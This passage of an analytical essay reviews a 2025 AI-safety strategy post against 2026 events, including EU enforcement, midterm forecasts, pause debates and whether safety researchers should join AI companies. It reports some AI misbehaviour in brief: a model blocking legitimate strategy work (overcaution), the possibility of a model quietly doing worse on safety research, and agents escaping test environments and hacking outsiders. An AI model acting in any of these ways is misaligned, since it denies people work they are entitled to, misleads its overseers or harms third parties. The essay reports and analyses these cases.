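But Lintz judged European work by its influence on Trump and missed Europe's direct power over American companies that sell there. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps within weeks, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked outsiders. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, so the Commission's powers may be narrower than they look, but they are binding, unlike the White House accord.

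### A treaty with China

Lintz's idea that Trump might make a Nixon-style treaty with China hasn't really been tested. Lintz also said it wasn't clear Trump would want one, and the comparison with Nixon, another hawk, works only if Trump does.

The administration's public position has been discouraging. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, advocated "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). MeriTalk pointed out that the summit's declaration stressed voluntary, industry-led measures, whereas the first of these summits, at Bletchley Park in 2023, had concentrated on safety.

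Rejecting global governance doesn't rule out a bargain between two governments, however. WIRED reported in June that Bessent could now begin exploring talks with China about a similar framework for advanced models, a step that had been on hold while the administration settled its domestic policy. Such talks are far from a treaty, and Trump has so far obtained less than Biden, who got Xi Jinping to agree in a non-binding joint statement in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

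### The midterm odds

Lintz warned his readers not to alienate the left, because Democrats might return to power before the crucial years were over. He gave them a 70% chance of winning the House in 2026, a 20% chance of a Senate majority and a 50% chance of winning the presidency in 2028. In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers. Early the morning after the vote, they had 220 House seats and 53 Senate seats, counting two independents, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026). The presidential forecast can't be checked until 2028.

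The Brier score, the usual measure for such forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Odds | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic House | 70% | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| Democratic Senate | 20% | Yes | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 |
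| Average | | | 0.365 |

On average, his forecasts scored worse than if he had put both at 50%. We can infer very little about his judgment from this, because with these two forecasts his average would be 0.365 or worse whenever the Democrats took the Senate, whatever happened in the House. If his odds were exactly right, that would happen one time in five.

Calibration means that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and checking it takes many forecasts. If an overconfident forecaster's "20%" events really happen 40% of the time, a Democratic Senate is only twice as likely as it would be if the forecaster were well calibrated, so this one result is weak evidence of overconfidence. The two results also aren't independent, because the same national swing produced both. *Democrats win Senate majority for Trump's final two years* (Sivak, 2026) reports that polls made the Democrats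 favourites for the Senate by Election Day, but Lintz was writing 21 months earlier.

His warning to keep the left's support has held up better than his Senate odds. Starting in January, House Democrats will have the power to subpoena witnesses, and CBS News' *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years* (2026) predicts many investigations of the administration. The administration's secret framework for AI models would be an obvious subject. But national AI legislation still won't be easy to pass with a Democratic Congress, because Trump can veto bills.

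### Was existential risk losing the argument?

Lintz said that existential risk had dropped out of the big AI stories, a claim that soon became outdated. He also said that his side was "not on track to win the debate" in "the circles which matter".

In April 2025 a group including Eli Lifland published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and may end up killing everyone. The following month Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. In September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller and was the kind of alarming story for a general audience that Lintz had found missing. In October the Future of Life Institute called, in a public statement, for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and scientific consensus that it was safe.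 The signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. A documentary about the danger, *The AI Doc*, premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2026.

The subject was getting attention again, but that did not mean people agreed about it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from spring 2026, cites an NBC News poll in which voters' net view of AI was worse than their view of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Yet in a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential risk came last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group. Lintz had written that the public was worried and that nobody was making use of that worry, which was still largely true a year later. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, organised under the name Stop the AI Race, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred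 people. Leading the Future, a network of political funds that backs the industry, had reported raising more than $75 million.

Transformer blames the safety movement's insularity. Members long preferred private meetings with officials to public campaigning, partly because they feared that publicity would set off a race to build superintelligence. The fear was reasonable, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. The people who feel AI's effects now, such as graduates who can't find work, mostly stayed outside the movement. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that people will come to a protest about jobs, surveillance and children's safety, and that these issues are symptoms of a few unaccountable companies gathering enormous power, which worries the safety movement too.

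Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He expects one that takes up everybody's complaints to drop existential risk in negotiations, and he thinks it could waste the movement's best assets, the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation. The Seismic poll partly supports his worry, because partners who rank extinction last have little reason to insist on addressing it.

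Events since 2025 include an example for each of them. The June order came about much as Leicht would like, through officials and companies with expert knowledge, and it produced a voluntary scheme that Trump can withdraw at any time. The 99–1 vote in the Senate came from a coalition more like McCoy's. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who co-sponsored the amendment, was worried mainly about children and musicians. The vote left the states free to pass binding laws on catastrophic risk, and two of the largest did so within six months.

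## What did it advise, and how good was the advice?

Lintz recommended both "mass movement building" and networking with the Trump administration, so his advice was compatible with both Leicht's approach and McCoy's. He left the details for a later post, which may never have appeared. None of the posts that LessWrong lists as linking to *The Game Board has been Flipped* is a follow-up by Lintz.

His suggestions fall into seven groups:

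- Communication with the general public and the right-leaning elite, through demonstrations of dangerous or misaligned AI, media work, movement building, and stories of how things could go wrong, perhaps including a good film.
- Jobs in leading AI companies, and organising inside them for better safety measures.
- Networking with the Trump administration or working in it, and writing policy proposals that suit Trump's faction or influential members of Congress.
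- Ideas for preventing power grabs, in which company leaders or politicians use advanced AI to take control.
- Using AI tools for safety and governance work, building organisations that can adopt new tools quickly, and getting governments to use "wise" AI advisers.
- Research on strategy, such as how long it would take to get from AGI to ASI and what the world would look like after AGI.
- High-risk investments in AI that would pay off enormously if AGI came soon.

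Events have supported some of the advice on communication and policy. The White House acted because of a dangerous ability that an AI model already had. Lintz wanted this kind of demonstration, though it came from the company that built the model. But he also asked "What are we pushing for?" and had no answer, which leaves both a mass movement and a network in Washington with little to ask for.

### The argument for preparing for early AGI

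An example with invented numbers shows when Lintz's 30% chance of AGI within four years is enough to make that scenario the top priority. In the example, someone has to choose between two plans, and the short-term plan is better if AGI comes early.

| Plan | Value if AGI comes within four years (30%) | Value if AGI comes later (70%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term plan | 10 | 4 | 5.8 |
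| Long-term plan | 0 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Short-term plan that keeps less of its value | 10 | 3 | 5.1 |

The short-term plan wins with a score of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, but it loses if it is worth only 3 when AGI comes late. At 30% odds of early AGI, the choice therefore depends on how much of the short-term work stays useful, which is what Lintz meant by saying the two "often don't trade off terribly much". This matters less at higher odds. With a 50% chance of early AGI, even the weaker version wins by 6.5 to 4, so the rise in many forecasts during 2026 helps his argument.

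He went further when he said that plans needing several years should be "heavily discounted". An EA Forum commenter objected that the discount should match the chance that AGI arrives first, so someone who sees a 25% chance of AGI by 2040 should discount a fifteen-year plan by only 25%. The long-term plan in the table is discounted this way, from 8 to 5.6. A much heavier discount makes sense only if early AGI is very likely or the plan would probably fail anyway.

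The zero in the table may also be too low for research. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that unfinished work can still give AI systems, or researchers working with them, more promising directions to pursue. If this benefit raises the long-term plan's value from 0 to just 1 when AGI comes early, the plan's expected value rises to 5.9 and it becomes the preferred option.

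A more systematic challenge came from Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill. They compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and ask how much good the same person could do in each. To value work on preventing an AI takeover, they multiply the amount it reduces takeover risk by the value of a future without a takeover.

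Taylor estimated that value by multiplying her estimates of the chances of avoiding four kinds of failure: extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, people in charge whose values aren't good enough, and a failure to reflect or cooperate well. She got 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 ≈ 0.21 for 2027 and 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 ≈ 0.27 for 2035. Work aimed at 2027 would have to reduce takeover risk by about 29% more to do as much good as work aimed at 2035. With MacAskill's numbers, the figure is 54%. Taylor and MacAskill say that the same exercise on another day could easily have favoured 2027, so their main contribution is including this value, which Lintz had left out.

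They still think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now, a group that includes many of Lintz's readers, should probably focus on the earlier dates. They disagree with him mainly about funders, who need time to spend large sums well, and about people trying to improve the long-run future in ways other than preventing a takeover.

The two sides disagree about whether people who prepare for early AGI lose little if AGI comes late. Forethought accepts this for many kinds of work but gives examples that need an early start, such as outreach to students, support for junior politicians, and building up AI safety research in China. Someone who waits until 2029 to begin these can't make up for the delay.

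tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, also gives a reason to act sooner than AGI forecasts alone would suggest. The post proposes that people discussing timelines should ask what humans can do to shape the outcome, as well as what AI can do. If the best opportunities disappear before AGI arrives, a late date for AGI is less reassuring.

### Should safety researchers join AI companies?

Lintz thought people should work at the leading companies because researchers there had access to much better models, and he expected outsiders to fall further behind. A critic on the EA Forum, apparently Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, disagreed, saying that over the previous year open models had come closer to the state of the art and researchers inside companies had mostly been in a worse position to do research than those outside.

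Lintz answered that he was thinking of the period around AGI and the run-up to ASI, when he expected companies to lock everything down. He also cited the critic's own recent writing about safety-minded people on the inside, and argued that eleven of them would surely be better than ten. He conceded that open models helped outsiders, but suspected that China would stop DeepSeek from releasing them.

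That hadn't happened by April 2026, when DeepSeek released V4-Pro. Participants in the discussion of *How far behind are open models?* matched it on one measure to closed models released five to nine months earlier. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

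Safety researchers can study open models, including their internal workings, without working for the company that made them. *Let's have more partial insiders* suggests that outsiders with promising results on open models ask a company to let them repeat the work on its closed ones. This supports the critic's view that useful research doesn't always require a company job.

Lintz's answer was about a later period. *Model access for third-parties*, written in June 2026, uses a forecast of that period in which the best internal models make software research 84 times as fast by February 2029. Models three months older make it nine times as fast, and models six months older make it 3.3 times as fast. The author thinks these numbers overstate the gap for outsiders, who will often do other kinds of work.

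A job at an AI company may not solve the problem. One commenter on the post pointed out that someone who joins a company now will probably not be at the leading one when safety work matters most. Even the leading company might let only a small group of employees use its best models. The commenter preferred to push for wider access early, which would also help safety researchers at companies that had fallen behind.

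Some outsiders already have part of an employee's access. *Let's have more partial insiders* gives METR and the UK's AI Security Institute as examples. An outside evaluator may see unreleased models or talk to company leaders while holding no shares and remaining free to criticise. But the company still controls a lot, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, thinks joining an AI company does active harm. About ten weeks after Lintz's essay, Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, argued that one person can't redirect a company of a thousand people with investors to satisfy. She expects the company to change the person instead. In comments elsewhere, she wrote that people who try to change the industry from within "are quickly captured and then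 rationalize together".

In 2016 Elmore still favoured placing safety people at OpenAI, when the company was small and its culture less settled. She now worries about outsiders too, because people who hope to work at an AI company, or have friends at one, may keep quiet about the danger.

Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to her that, in his experience, corruption wasn't inevitable. He thought pressure to keep quiet was a bigger problem for people who wanted jobs in AI policy. He also argued that working at a company can give people expertise and a better platform, and that a recent Google DeepMind paper on safety would have had much less impact from an unaffiliated group. Another commenter, calebp, added that employees can influence how companies deploy their models and blow the whistle to governments.

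A commenter called Jason took no side but thought people underestimate how much money and prestige affect their judgment. He suggested that those who take the jobs save most of the salary, keep friends outside the company, and publicly commit in advance to conditions for leaving. The public commitment is useful because people whose judgment has been affected may believe it hasn't, and others can check whether those conditions have been met.

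OpenAI's record in 2024 gives both sides some evidence. In May it disbanded its superalignment team, which it had created the year before to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. The company said it was spreading the work across its other research teams. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, praises Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, for giving up a large fraction of his family's wealth to speak freely.

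Leike and Kokotajlo were willing to oppose OpenAI in public, which doesn't fit Elmore's prediction that everyone who joins will be corrupted. The end of Leike's team better fits her other claim that the company's safety teams proved expendable. Lintz was also unsure whether organising inside companies was worthwhile if it removed the most conscientious people from influential positions.

### AI tools for safety work

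Lintz's advice to adopt AI tools assumed that they would be useful for safety and governance work. That is least certain for work without clear right answers, where models had done poorly in METR's tests. *Model access for third-parties* argues that outsiders may gain less from AI than company staff do, because outsiders often want help with policy or conceptual research, while companies tune their models for tasks such as coding. It proposes that outsiders build tests of the work they care about, so that companies can train their models to do better on them.

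A model might also do worse work on safety research without saying so. A researcher could then conclude that a good idea had failed when the model hadn't properly tried it. One way to check would be to give the model the same task under different descriptions.

Open refusals are easier to notice, and outsiders have already had trouble with them. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, one researcher said that cybersecurity safeguards had been "a huge issue" for work on controlling untrusted AI. A researcher at Forethought said that Claude Fable fairly often blocked strategy work, even though the work was mostly reviewing documents and thinking things through. Lintz had expected price to be the obstacle and suggested that funders might subsidise access, citing OpenAI's $200-a-month plan. *Model access for third-parties* says that funders can probably cover rising prices, and that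 the bigger worry is that companies won't release their best models at all.

### Investments and power grabs

A difficulty with the investment advice is that the investments would pay most in the scenario where extra money is least useful. Forethought agrees that stakes in today's leading AI companies are most valuable if AGI comes soon, but it expects money to be hard to use in that case because there would be little time to start projects or train researchers.

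Lintz partly dealt with this by saying the gains should come as long before AGI as possible. Money might also buy AI labour, which needs no recruitment, but only if AI companies sell outsiders good enough models. Investing in those companies also creates a conflict of interest. When a commenter asked Elmore about it, she called such investing hazardous because it ties the investor's success to the companies' success.

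Preventing power grabs is a better fit for short timelines, because the danger seems worse if AGI comes early and work on misaligned AI doesn't address it. Taylor's personal guesses for 2027 give the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage through AI and, if it does, a 22% chance that a small group then seizes power. For China, she puts these chances at 10% and 50%. The combined risk of a power grab is about 24% (0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50). For 2035 she lowers the American coup risk to 10%, partly because slower progress would give institutions more time to prepare.

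### Calls for a pause

Some readers wanted Lintz to be more ambitious. One LessWrong commenter proposed that the leading companies agree in advance that, when one of them builds an AI that can improve itself, they will share it and spend a year using it for alignment research without letting it improve itself. Another replied that this relied on the organisations that had done most to increase the risk, and preferred lobbying the American and British governments to shut down or nationalise the leading companies.

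The second commenter thought that China and Russia might then stop racing too, since their rulers fear what AI could do for rebels. To encourage this, the commenter suggested helping them get AI to surveil their own people. This would strengthen two authoritarian governments, and the case for it relies on a guess about their motives. The commenter admitted that the whole plan offered only "a tiny shred of hope".

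Elmore is more optimistic about a pause, because countries have made nonproliferation treaties before and she thinks coordination is easier than alignment. Cotton-Barratt replied that AI is also a hugely valuable commercial technology, so governments would give up more by stopping. He thought a pause would need a major change first, such as near-consensus among scientists, public alarm about AI's effects on everyday life, or AI tools that help people reason and cooperate. Both sides could therefore use Lintz's advice on communication, but the supporters of a pause can say what the campaign should demand.

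Other readers apparently questioned his advice to put less effort into the EU and the UK. Their objection looks stronger now that the European Commission has binding powers over AI models.

### Did people and funders change course?

Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* also argued that a "changed political gameboard" had made the 2023 approach to safety policy obsolete. At least one prominent safety researcher, Joe Carlsmith, took a company job, at Anthropic. In Shapira's interview *Holly Elmore exposes AI doom enablers*, Elmore called him a sellout for doing so.

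MacAskill's essay on effective altruism, the movement that gave AI safety much of its early support, offers the clearest account of a wider shift. He reported that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses, and that fellowships for training safety researchers were growing very fast. He also expected billions of dollars in new donations from hundreds of people whose stakes in AI companies had risen in value, though that money still had to reach useful projects.

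People moved more readily into some of Lintz's priorities than others. MacAskill listed AI-enabled coups among the areas that still had almost no pipeline of new researchers, and said very few people were working out what the movement's priorities should be. He noted that a technical safety researcher could start on around $1 million a year, including shares, whereas public campaigners earned much less and received more abuse. At that pay, the companies would probably have attracted safety researchers whatever Lintz had advised.
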